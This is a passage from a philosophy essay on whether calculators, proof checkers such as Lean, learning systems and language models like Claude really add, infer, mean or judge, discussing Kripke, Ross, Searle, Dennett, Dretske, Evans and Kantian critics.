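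Ross breaks with Kripke at premise 3. To add, a machine must be adding and not doing something incompatible, so if nothing settles which it is doing, it is not adding. Ross says it "adds the way puppets walk". He compares it to a flight simulator, which trains pilots although nobody in it flies. He concludes that thoughts are not merely physical, though they may have a physical medium, as speech does.

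### The same doubt about people

Premise 1 is hard to deny, and Ross answers the talk of simulation well. But Kripke's doubt was originally about people. Everyone has done only finitely many sums, and those sums also fit functions other than addition. Looking inward does not help. A person may have the formula for addition in mind, or remember learning to count two heaps of marbles together, but she has applied the formula and the word "count" only finitely often too, so one can reinterpret them in the same way as "plus".

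Ross holds that we can be sure that we add and that machines don't, but our certainty that we add is not evidence about what adding consists of. A materialist can be equally certain that we add, and conclude that some physical process must have a definite form and that premise 2 is therefore false. An immaterial process would not obviously be more definite. If a soul had added a million pairs of numbers, its answers would fit addition and many other functions, and we could still ask what made it add. If Ross answers that the soul's acts just are definite, a materialist may say the same about the acts of a brain. The examples therefore do not distinguish people from machines unless something else has already done so. *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Feser, 2013) defends Ross against several critics, including Robert Pasnau and Paul Churchland.

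One can also attack premise 2 directly. What a thing is for may settle which function it has, even if its behaviour does not. Marcus points out that when a dropped glass doesn't break, it's a fluke, but when an alarm clock doesn't ring at seven or a flower doesn't bloom in spring, something is wrong with it. The worn calculator that shows 75 for 48 + 37 is defective because people made it for adding. Its function depends on their purposes, so Ross could say that the definiteness is all in their minds. But the flower's function doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, and if natural selection gave brains functions too, a brain could make mistakes without a designer.

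This deals with breakdowns better than with quus. An ancestor who could tell that two lions and three lions make five would have survived just as well whether her brain's function was to add or to do something that gave the same answers up to a million. Selection could not have favoured one over the other on the basis of cases that never arose.

Simplicity may fill this gap. Addition has a shorter description than quus, a function that switches to 5 at some point, so addition seems the better account of what the calculator does. A sceptic will reply that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about, and that quus looks complicated only to people who already have a word for "plus". If "quus" were the basic word, plus would be the function that needed an exception.

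A better version of the reply appeals to how the calculator is built, not how people describe it. When it adds, it treats each column of digits the same way and carries where necessary. To compute quus, it would need a part that detected numbers of 57 or more and changed the result, and an engineer could open the case and find no such part. Ross says that no description of a machine's mechanism, however detailed, would remove the indefiniteness about which function it computes, since one can always invent a function that differs somewhere nobody will look. But such a function fits the mechanism less well if nothing in it would produce the difference.

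The lack of such a part does not show that the calculator computes sums of any length, because it has only eight digits. Likewise, a child who has learned to add in columns would run out of paper and patience long before she could add two numbers of a billion digits, but we say that she can add, because she would go on in the same way if she had more of both.

Ross has another reason for treating the child and the calculator differently. He says that adding is a form of understanding, and that people add numbers while machines only process signals that represent them. This objection would apply even to a machine whose workings fitted addition and ruled out quus and every other function. To answer it, one would have to explain how signals in a machine could be about numbers for the machine itself, and not just for the people who read its display.

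## How a computing mechanism can respect logical relations

Ross's objection is compatible with a machine's signals always following arithmetic. How physical signals can follow arithmetic or logic is an engineering question, and we can answer it by examining a device that makes only one kind of inference.

### A machine for one inference

Suppose a tray holds cards. Some have a single letter on them, and others have two letters with an arrow between them. A scanner and a printer beside the tray repeat four steps:

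1. Take the next card that has an arrow.
2. Compare the letter on the left of the arrow with the letter on each single-letter card.
3. If one has the same shape, print the letter on the right of the arrow on a new card and add it to the tray.
4. If none has the same shape, print nothing.

Suppose someone enters "p → q" and "p" into a machine. The machine prints "q" because the second input matches the symbol before the arrow. If she enters "p → q" and "q" instead, it prints nothing, because "q" comes after the arrow. People sometimes wrongly infer "p" in the second case. If it rained last night, the streets are wet, but wet streets don't prove that it rained, since a cleaning lorry may have passed.

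The scanner reacts only to shapes, and it would work in the same way if the letters meant nothing. But suppose we read each letter as a statement and the arrow as "if ... then". In elementary logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false:

| p | q | if p then q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The premises "if p then q" and "p" are both true only in the first row, where q is also true. The machine therefore never adds a false card to a tray of true ones. Logicians call such a procedure "sound". It is not "complete", because it misses some valid conclusions. For example, "if p then r" follows from "if p then q" and "if q then r", but the machine cannot print an arrow.

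Turing arrived at the general idea by thinking about a clerk who calculates on squared paper. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), he argued that the clerk can take in only a few symbols at a time and has only a limited number of relevant "states of mind". Her present state and those symbols determine what she writes and where she looks next. An engineer can put these steps in a table and build a machine that follows it. Neither the clerk nor the machine needs to understand what the calculation is for.

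The American philosopher Jerry Fodor applied this idea to thinking in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He held that thoughts are sentence-like symbols in the brain, and that thinking consists of operations on them. A symbol's shape can have effects, much as the shape of a key determines which locks it opens. Logicians had shown that the validity of many inferences depends only on the form of the sentences. An engineer can therefore build a machine that makes these inferences by responding only to the shapes of the symbols. The philosopher John Haugeland summed this up in the slogan "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself."

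The card machine also avoids one fault in Brewer's hypnotist case, where any new belief would have made the woman believe there were twelve children. In the machine, the match between the two p's both makes the argument valid and triggers the printer.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Lean, a programming language and proof checker, applies the same principle to most of mathematics. In Lean, a statement is a "type" and a proof of it is an expression of that type. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. If *h* is such a function and *k* is a proof of p, then *h* applied to *k* is a proof of q. To check this step, a part of Lean called the kernel compares the type *h* requires with the type of *k*. If someone supplies a proof of q where *h* requires a proof of p, the types differ and the kernel rejects the step.

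Freer and Subramanian's *Lean* (2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it comes from a professor, an AI system or a lucky guess. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* recounts that the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his proofs in 2020 because nobody else knew the field well enough to judge it. After six months, the check showed that he had been right.

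On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could check by hand.

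The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had already vetted its wording of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib words it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output file, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that the central theorems rest on only three standard axioms.

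Lean might itself contain a mistake. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that bugs that would let a false proof through are rare, but tend to occur where the developers never thought to test. It therefore presents a second checker, written independently of the first. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that having several versions helps because a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. For two of the programs that checked Alpöge's work, there is also a mathematical guarantee, which assumes set theory, that no faulty argument can get past them.

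Mathematicians now rely on Lean for results of this importance. OpenAI had also put its solution of the Navier-Stokes problem into Lean in September 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

All this refutes the claim that causal processes cannot track validity, which Haldane gave up after thinking about much simpler computers. Every state of the computers that ran these checks has physical causes, yet whether the computers accept a proof depends on whether each step is valid. If someone deleted a necessary step from Alpöge's code, the kernel would reject the result. An opponent may answer that the kernel tracks only whether a proof follows certain rules, and that logicians had to establish that those rules are valid. But a student who checks a proof line by line also relies on rules, and nobody concludes from this that she cannot track validity.

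Accepting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not show that the kernel judges the hypothesis to be true. Experts had to make sure that Mathlib's wording matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. If the wording had been wrong, the kernel would have accepted a proof of some other statement while working perfectly. Accepting a proof also changes nothing else in the kernel, whereas a number theorist who learns that the hypothesis is true can sharpen her estimates of how many primes there are below a given number, and will distrust any calculation that conflicts with it.

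The mathematicians were in an odd position as well. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, whom ENTER.CO quotes, called the proof very likely correct but said that no human yet understood it. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge himself acknowledged that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. They resembled Brandom's farmer, who knows that a chick is male because a reliable sorter told him. They could infer from the checkers' verdict that the hypothesis is true, but could not see why it is true. The kernel went through every step, but it is doubtful that it took any premise to support a conclusion, as Boghossian's condition requires. (Whether Claude did so is a question about language models.)

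### Borrowed meaning

Whether the card machine's inferences are valid depends on how we read the arrow. They are valid if the arrow means "if...then", and also if it means "and", because q follows from "p and q" and "p". They are invalid if it means "or", since the machine would then go from "it is raining or snowing" and "it is raining" to "it is snowing". The machine behaves the same way on all three readings. This resembles, on a small scale, Kripke's doubt about which function a calculator computes, and it suggests that the machine's users supply whatever meaning its symbols have.

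In *Miracles*, C. S. Lewis similarly compared the brain to a radio. The announcer's voice depends on the state of the set and stops if someone throws a brick at the set, but it does not originate there. Lewis observed that we would pay no attention to the news if we knew that nobody was at the microphone. Hasker's remark about television sets extends the comparison to computers.

The radio comparison does not fit Lean very well. A radio repeats what an announcer has already said. Lean's developers supplied the rules and the meanings of the symbols, but no programmer had worked out whether Alpöge's 17 million lines were valid. A defender of Lewis should therefore base the objection on meaning, not on whether a machine can produce anything new.

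In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English and boxes of Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the characters that the rules prescribe and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that following rules about shapes is not enough for understanding, and that any meaning in a computer's symbols lies in the minds of its programmers and users.

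Many critics replied that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head, so that he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This is persuasive about the man's own point of view, but it is less clear what to conclude about the process he carries out. A rule book that could answer any question would be so vast that our intuitions about memorising it are poor evidence. The example does show that good answers alone do not prove that the person giving them understands them.

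Haugeland drew the distinction behind this dispute, between original and derivative intentionality, or "aboutness". A symbol has derivative intentionality if it gets its content from something that already has that content. Sorin Baiasu, in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives Haugeland's example of a secret signal, which means what it does only because two people have agreed on its meaning. If their thoughts also got their content from something else, and that from something else again, the chain would never end, so some intentionality must be original. But Haugeland did not think it followed that only minds can have original intentionality.

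Daniel Dennett replied that our own meanings are borrowed too. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he described a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where its new owners use it to accept quarter-balboas, which have the same size and weight. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but because of its new use, accepting a quarter-balboa is no longer a mistake and accepting an American quarter now is.

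Dennett then imagined a man who wants to live to see the 25th century, so he builds a robot to protect the capsule where he will lie frozen. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and over the centuries it may form plans that its builder never foresaw. Searle would have to say that its plans have only borrowed meaning, because it exists to serve its builder. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe animals as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argued that if the robot has no meaning of its own because it was built for something else's benefit, then neither do we.

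Searle's supporters can object that natural selection has no purposes and so cannot pass any on. Dennett could agree and reply that a state can then acquire meaning without getting it from anyone. His argument shows that being designed does not by itself rule out meaning, but it does not establish that any existing machine's symbols mean something to the machine, because that might require more than a history of usefulness.

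### Meaning acquired by learning

Fred Dretske tried to identify what more it needs. In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), he denied that computers add, because what their symbols mean to us has no influence on what the computers do with them. *Explaining Behavior* (1988) sets out how meaning could have such an influence:

1. A state *C* indicates a condition *F* if, in the system's normal surroundings, *C* occurs only when *F* holds.
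2. The system does better if it responds to *F* with a movement *M*.
3. Learning therefore connects *C* to *M*, and it does so because *C* indicates *F*.
4. *C* now has the function of indicating *F*. If it later occurs without *F*, it misrepresents how things are.

For example, a jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. Afterwards, it avoids butterflies with similar orange and black wings. A state of the jay's brain has come to control this behaviour because that state indicated monarchs. If the jay avoids a viceroy, a different butterfly that looks much the same, it is making a mistake, even though nobody assigned a meaning to its brain states.

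A machine could go through the same steps. A heating controller for the cold room could have ten sensors, whose connections to the heating switch change whenever a pipe freezes. After a few winters, only the sensor beside the pipe would turn on the heating, because only its readings had reliably indicated frost. The engineer need not have known which sensor this would be, whereas she wired the frost alarm as she did because she knew which sensor would indicate frost.

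Meaning makes a difference here, as it did not when the soprano shattered the glass, because the sensor would not be connected to the switch if its readings had indicated something else. Dretske's critics point out that a voltage alone operates the switch tonight, and that what the readings indicated in past winters only explains how the connection arose. Dretske accepted this distinction, calling the cause that sets off an effect the "triggering cause" and the cause that connected the two the "structuring cause". When a doorbell rings, the triggering cause is someone pressing the button, and the structuring cause is the electrician's work in wiring the button to the bell. Content belongs to the second kind of explanation, so it has a real part in explaining what the controller does, though a smaller one than most people had in mind when they said that a belief made them act.

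The controller's goal may still be borrowed, since the engineer chose what would count as failure, but the jay did not choose to find poison unpleasant either. If evolution can supply the jay's standard without depriving its states of meaning, it is hard to see why an engineer cannot do the same for the controller.

Dretske's proposal has more difficulty with mathematics. A sensor can indicate frost because frost is sometimes present and sometimes absent, but the Riemann hypothesis could not have been false. Every state therefore occurs only when the hypothesis is true, so indication cannot distinguish a state that represents it from one that represents nothing. Lean's kernel also doesn't learn, since its rules stay the same from one proof to the next. Dretske's proposal thus answers the charge of borrowed meaning well for simple states about changing surroundings, but it doesn't help Lean.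 The jay and the controller have states that can be mistaken, but neither can give or withdraw a reason.

### Evans's Apperception Engine

Kant held that a thinker must not only have states that each indicate something, but also combine them into the experience of one world. In *The Apperception Engine*, Evans (2022) treats Kant's account of this as a specification for a computer program. On Evans's reading, making sense of a stream of sensations means reinterpreting it as a representation of lasting objects whose attributes change according to general laws, not just predicting the next sensation.

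In the experiment that Evans describes in detail, two light sensors, *a* and *b*, produce a noisy sequence of 50 readings. The program receives the readings in a single list, with no information about which of them belong to the same moment. Each reading may be simultaneous with the one before it or later than it, which gives 2⁴⁹ possible groupings, or more than 500 trillion. The program has to choose a grouping, sort the readings under concepts by means of a small neural network, and find rules that explain the sequence. Whatever it constructs has to meet conditions that Evans takes from Kant:

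- The readings form one connected whole, and every object lies within a single space.
- For every change, there is a causal rule that covers it.
- For every pair of incompatible attributes, there is a rule of the form "either this or that, but not both".
- Any object that falls under a concept has a particular attribute to match, even if no sensor has detected the object.
- Every concept occurs in some rule that sets out exclusive alternatives.

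Endless interpretations satisfy these conditions. For instance, the program could put every reading under the same concept, so that nothing ever changed and it needed no causal rules. Evans therefore made it prefer short theories and fine distinctions, and weigh the two against each other.

It settled on two concepts, *p* and *q*, which roughly correspond to a sensor's being on or off. It also introduced a third object, *c*, that was not in the input. The first four moments come out like this:

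| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor *a* | *p* | *q* | *p* | *p* |
| Sensor *b* | *p* | *p* | *q* | *p* |
| Invented object *c* | *q* | *p* | *p* | *q* |

Two rules explain the pattern. Whatever is *q* becomes *p* at the next moment, and its neighbour on the right becomes *q*. The three objects are arranged in a ring, so *q* keeps moving around it. Without *c*, *q* would disappear at the fourth moment and reappear, unexplained, at the fifth. The program also assigns *c* a particular shade of grey at every moment, which meets Kant's demand that concepts relate to something sensible. Baiasu reports that a program of this Kantian type has done about as well as people at predicting the next letter in a sequence.

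Evans regards spontaneity as central to the design. Like a Kantian agent, the program may adopt any rules that meet the conditions of unity. Evans writes in the agent's voice, "I am continually constructing the program that I then execute". The program is certainly independent of its input, because the 50 readings do not determine how it will interpret them. But Evans supplied the conditions and the preferences, and an ordinary computation finds the interpretation that best fits them. In Kant's terms, the program's spontaneity is relative, like that of the watch.

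Evans has a partial reply, which also bears on Kant's objection to implanted rules. According to Evans, the conditions of unity are the minimum that anything must satisfy for there to be a single subject, so they are not peculiar to this program. If that is right, their origin does not make them arbitrary. But that would still not make the program aware that they are necessary, and Ellis would say that a thinker must be aware of this.

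The experiment weakens Pippin's comparison with accurate representations that have no bearing on one another. In Evans's program, the place of a reading in time depends on which causal rules the program has formed, and those rules depend on the other readings. But the program is much less like someone who can answer for a claim. It receives the whole sequence at once, so if a new reading arrived, it would have to build another theory from scratch and would not be giving up the old one because of the new evidence. This is a limitation of the present version, and nothing in Evans's approach prevents a later one from revising its theories.

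The lack of self-consciousness is a more serious gap. Evans says that the program implements the unity that comes from connecting representations, but not the ability to attach "I think" to them. Allison had already complained that functionalist readings of Kant leave out this ability. Baiasu considers a stronger claim made for such programs, that they are cognitive agents because they count their own sensor readings as representing a world. He argues that whoever counts them this way must at least be able to be conscious of doing so, and that nothing in the program provides this ability. He notes that the stronger claim does not appear in Evans's 2022 chapter.

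Evans plans to let the program sense some of its own activity and form a theory about it, as it now does about its light sensors. The program would then have evidence of what it was doing, and its theory might be wrong. But this resembles introspection, which Kant called inner sense, and a program that discovered its judgements by observing them would still lack apperception. Baiasu concludes only that the claim to cognitive agency is unwarranted so far, which leaves open whether some other program could have apperception.

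## Whether language models make judgements

Evans's program could not revise its theory of two light sensors when a new reading arrived. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seems to do much better. It can respond to "it is cold in here" with "the pipes may freeze", and if someone adds that the thermometer is broken, it can produce a retraction. Brandom's parrot could do neither. Critics reply that the model makes no judgements and only produces the sentences that someone making judgements would produce.

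### From a text to the next word

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes how a language model processes a text such as "The room is at 3 degrees and getting colder, so the pipes may". The program divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. At first the list for "pipes" carries no information about the rest of the sentence. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates every list with information from earlier tokens, so the list for "pipes" can come to carry the information that the room is cold. A small neural network then processes the lists further. From the final list, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.

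A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If *z*ₖ is the score of token *k*, then

*P*(*k*) = exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that only two words are possible, "freeze" with a score of 2 and "burst" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, "freeze" has a probability of about 88 per cent. At a temperature of 2, it has about 73 per cent, and near 0 it is almost certain. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the whole process. It can also simply take the most probable token every time, which Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, call greedy decoding.

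The model's weights, the numbers that control each layer, come from training. In the first phase, the model receives the beginning of an existing text, such as the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* up to "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", and computes probabilities for the next word. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly so that "way" becomes more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, people or other models rate the model's replies, and further training makes highly rated replies more likely. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes an additional stage for "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In mathematics and programming, software can check the results, and training rewards correct ones.

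The next token therefore depends on the text so far, the weights and, usually, a random number. A model with other weights might continue the same text differently, so the model has some independence from its input, like Turing's wheel. It is not independent of all prior causes, because training produced the weights, and even the random number normally comes from a calculation that starts from a chosen value, or seed. A truly random number would not help, since chance would only make the output depend less on any grounds for it.

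A full list of a language model's weights and the numbers in its layers would not contain the word "mistaken", just as the physiologist's records did not. If the brain is a causal system, people and models are alike in all three respects. Anyone who argues that people make judgements and models do not would therefore need to identify something else that models lack.

### "It only predicts the next word"

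In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", because they put words together according to probabilities. Many people conclude that statistics fully explain a model's output, leaving nothing for beliefs or judgements to explain. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that this follows only if the statistical explanation competes with an explanation in terms of beliefs and judgements, and is the better of the two.

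They doubt that the explanations compete. A neurologist can explain why a woman said "the pipes may freeze" without mentioning her beliefs, and few people conclude that she has none. Anyone who concludes from a similar explanation that a model has no beliefs has to conclude the same about her, or explain the difference. Predicting words is also less simple than it sounds, because the ability to reason would help a model continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" and countless other arguments with different contents.

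The statistical explanation is simpler, but it explains too little. "It predicted the next word" fits anything a model could produce, so it gives no idea what to expect. The hypothesis that a model can work out what other people believe predicts success in new tests of that ability, and those tests could prove the hypothesis wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for consciousness. Models learn from people's descriptions of their experiences, which plausibly explains why models produce such descriptions, whether or not they experience anything.

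Bender and her colleagues also argued that a model's words cannot express thoughts, because its training on text never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This argument concerns a model's history, so it does not count against people, who learn to speak by talking to one another. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent what writers and readers think, because this helps it predict what writers will write or what readers will rate highly. A description of the training is not enough to rule this out.

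An experiment by Li and colleagues (2023) shows that predicting symbols can involve more than copying them. They trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained another program, called a probe, to work out from the numbers in the model's layers whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or neither. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the experiment at length.

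The probe might have reconstructed the board from traces of the moves without the model itself using any information about the board. To test this, the researchers changed the numbers that seemed to stand for a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The model also did equally well on games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, although the researchers had left all such games out of its training. Later work suggests that the model chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones.

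Training preserved certain states of the Othello model because they helped it track the board, and the heating controller has its sensor for a similar reason. The Othello model is good evidence that a system trained to predict symbols can represent what the symbols are about. But a system can represent something without judging it, as the heating controller does.

Other critics take models' mistakes as a sign that the models merely repeat what they have memorised. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the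 Ark was Noah's. In both cases a familiar question prompts a familiar answer, and one such lapse doesn't show that the person or model was incapable of thinking the question through. Memorising also cannot explain Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, since there was no earlier proof to memorise.

### Answering for what one has said

Brandom treats an assertion as a commitment that others can hold the speaker to, which suggests a different test. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad tried it on Claude Sonnet in November 2025 by asking whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model replied that regulation was better than a ban, because adults should be free to choose their relationships and such programs give lonely people "genuine comfort", though they also carry risks.

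Muhammad then asked Claude to reconsider in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude treated these as serious concerns but kept its conclusion, on the grounds that governments regulate social media rather than ban it. Muhammad objects that Claude did not revise its appeal to free choice, which is weaker if companies manipulate lonely users. Finally, he stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. Claude acknowledged that such evidence would contradict its claim about comfort and weaken the assumption that adults were making informed choices, and that severe harm would make a ban easier to defend. But it never stated outright that its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how someone ought to revise a view without quite revising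 its own.

The last prompt is weaker evidence than Muhammad suggests. A careful person may well answer "if that is so, I was wrong" when a stranger mentions unnamed studies, and Brandom's rules allow a speaker to wait until the other has shown she is entitled to her claim. Muhammad accepts that caution can be sensible, but thinks it let Claude avoid retracting its claim here. Three prompts cannot show which description is right. A better test would start from evidence that the model had already accepted.

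Muhammad also considers the objection that many people would hedge in the same way. He replies that a person's evasions are lapses within a practice that can correct them. Her friends can remind her tomorrow of what she said today, and if she takes it back, they can hold her to the retraction too. He thinks that in Claude's case only the reader keeps track of what was said.

This lack has nothing to do with causes, but it is less complete than Muhammad suggests. During a conversation, Claude's earlier replies are part of the text from which it computes the next one, so a user can confront it with them. After the conversation they may be gone. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the agents they discuss, models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, begin each session with no memory of the previous one. But a man with severe amnesia who forgets every conversation within an hour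 can still judge that the room is cold, even though he cannot answer for that judgement tomorrow. Long-term accountability matters more for responsibility than for judgement. Muhammad's practical advice that people should remain responsible for important decisions holds either way.

A related argument relies on the fact that a model's weights stay fixed while people use it. The philosopher Grace Helton holds that someone has a belief only if she ought to change it in response to strong evidence against it, and that she ought to do so only if she can. A model with fixed weights would then have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the numbers in the model's layers also matter, and these change with every new sentence in the conversation. If a user writes that the thermometer is broken, the model can stop treating its reading as evidence. They think Helton's argument might show that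 nothing stored in the weights is a belief, but that a model could still have beliefs while it processes a conversation.

### Truth and the cost of error

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a language model does not evaluate whether anything is true. They describe its output as a random walk on a graph, in which each step leads from one token to another with a certain probability. True and false sentences are both paths through the graph, and nothing in the process distinguishes them. They add that a model "must predict" and cannot suspend judgement as human beings can, and that its errors have no consequences for it. In their view, better performance would not change this, because the fault lies in how models produce their answers.

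However, any system whose present state fixes the chances of its next one can be described as a random walk, perhaps even a brain. Nerve impulses also follow the same laws whether the resulting judgement is true or false. The description leaves out truth, but that does not show that the model is insensitive to it. One has to find out what determines the probabilities. In the Othello model, they depended on a largely accurate representation of the board.

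Floridi and colleagues give a more concrete version of the argument. A model asked why a car might not start on a cold morning may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then add that the battery is the most likely cause. A mechanic who said this would have compared the two explanations. They say the model adds it because people often end explanations this way in the texts it learned from. They think models can suggest hypotheses but do not test them.

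One can test this by changing the question. If the user adds that the headlights are bright and the starter motor turns quickly, the battery becomes a much less likely cause. A model that usually changed its answer to fit such details would be doing more than ending with a stock phrase. It might still lack an appreciation of why the new details matter, which Brewer asked for, but it would be hard to claim that it never weighs one explanation against another.

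The way reasoning models are trained also raises a difficulty for both papers. When software rewards correct solutions, training favours correct steps over steps that merely sound plausible. Programming agents run tests on their code and change it if the tests fail. Floridi and colleagues think the need for such outside help confirms that models cannot verify anything themselves. But a person can check something with outside help, as the woman in the cold room does when she uses a thermometer to check the temperature.

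A model has to produce some token, but it can produce the words "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider this just a phrase, with no inner sense of uncertainty behind it. Whether they are right depends on what leads the model to produce it. If the model did so mainly when its other answers would have been unreliable, the words would be more than a phrase.

A remaining objection is that a language model has no stake in whether it is wrong. People often judge things that do not matter to them, such as whether the number of tiles on a bathroom wall is odd, so a judgement need not have consequences for the person who makes it. Perhaps that person must still care in general about getting things right. Maraguat found this intuition, that whoever judges aims at the truth, behind Pippin's argument. Training gives a model a standard of success, but it is hard to tell whether the standard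 belongs to the model or only to its trainers. As with the jay's dislike of poison, the fact that the standard came from outside does not settle the question alone.

### Whether only living beings can think

In *On the Impossibility of Kantbots*, Hanna argues that no machine could ever judge. He gives ten reasons why there cannot be a Kantbot, a conscious, intelligent computer that equals Kant's achievements. He holds that consciousness and intelligence are forms of a whole living animal in its surroundings, and he compares looking for them in the brain alone to looking for a university in its administration building.

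The first two reasons amount to the claim that only animals can be conscious and only conscious animals can be intelligent. Someone who believes machines can think will not accept this as a premise. Hanna may be right that thinking belongs to a whole creature and not to its brain, but other kinds of whole system might also think. People produce thinkers by having children, but this doesn't show that it is the only way. Grzankowski and colleagues add that cognitive scientists still disagree about whether consciousness requires a body, and some language models already control robot arms.

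In his ninth reason, Hanna argues that computers are automata, whether deterministic or not, and that automata cannot have free will, which he thinks computers would need in order to pretend to be machines. The same objection would apply to people if their brains were causal systems, so Hanna has to deny that living bodies are mechanisms. He adds that a computer cannot pretend to be a computer because nothing can pretend to be what it already is. But by the same reasoning, a human being cannot pretend to be a human being, so the example doesn't show that machines lack an ability people have.

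In the tenth, Hanna argues that a computer can operate only within a framework of meanings and social practices that people have provided, whereas people provide their own. Humanity as a whole does provide its own, but a single child gets her language and most of her standards from others, and she can judge long before she contributes to them.

A more promising argument connects life with judgement through self-maintenance. A living thing has to keep itself going, so some outcomes are bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. This might give it something to lose by being wrong, which models seem not to have. The argument would exclude present language models because they do not have to maintain themselves, rather than because their states have causes. It would not obviously exclude Dennett's robot, which had to find energy and avoid danger for centuries.

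### Unity without a self

Kant's readers have asked whether a language model has the unity he required of a thinker. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi argues that models perform what Kant called synthesis, the combining of many representations into a whole. The resulting unity is "that of a structure, not of a self". A model has no direct access to the outside world, but it relates its representations to one another so that they form "a world within". Fazi does not claim that models understand anything or are aware of themselves.

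In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson (2025) doubts that there is such a separate world. When a model invents a book, people call this an error, and it can be an error only if the model's words are about the world in which the book does not exist. Denson also thinks that Kant's "I think" is the wrong model for a computer. He prefers Jean-Paul Sartre's early view that experience can be unified without a self that unifies it.

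Fazi answers that the error exists only for the people who read the output. For the model, an output counts as true if it coheres with its other representations. If she is right, models make no judgements about our world, because a judgement that the room is cold has to be wrong when the room is warm, however well it coheres with everything else. Denson's view allows for such mistakes. But a broken thermometer can also be wrong about the room, so being capable of error is not enough for judgement. Neither Fazi's account nor Denson's supplies what Kant thought a judgement needs, a thinker who can attach "I think" to it. If models lack such a thinker, causation is not the reason. Models readily produce the word "I", so their use of it does not show whether they meet Kant's requirement.

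In *Fellow Cognizants?*, Ranaee (2025) starts from Kant's view that cognition requires both sensibility, through which objects are given, and understanding. Ranaee concludes that a strict Kantian should remain agnostic about whether language models have cognition, because we have no access to what, if anything, things are like for them, or to how they process language internally. The second reason has become weaker to the extent that probes like the one for Othello reveal some of that processing. Ranaee also considers a revised Kantianism in which basic concepts such as cause and substance concern the workings of language. On that view, a language model might have cognition.

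Kant also sorted judgements by form into a table, and Seo (2026) argues in *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments in Kant's Perspective* that a neural network's outputs fit no single place in it. Suppose a program outputs 1 for pictures that contain a human face and 0 for all others. The 0 might mean "this picture does not have a human face" or "this picture has a non-human face", and Kant treats these as different forms of judgement. A program that sorts pictures into cars, cats and dogs might recognise a dog only by ruling out the other two. Seo adds that softmax turns every output into a judgement of possibility, such as "63 per cent cat", even for a necessary truth of logic.

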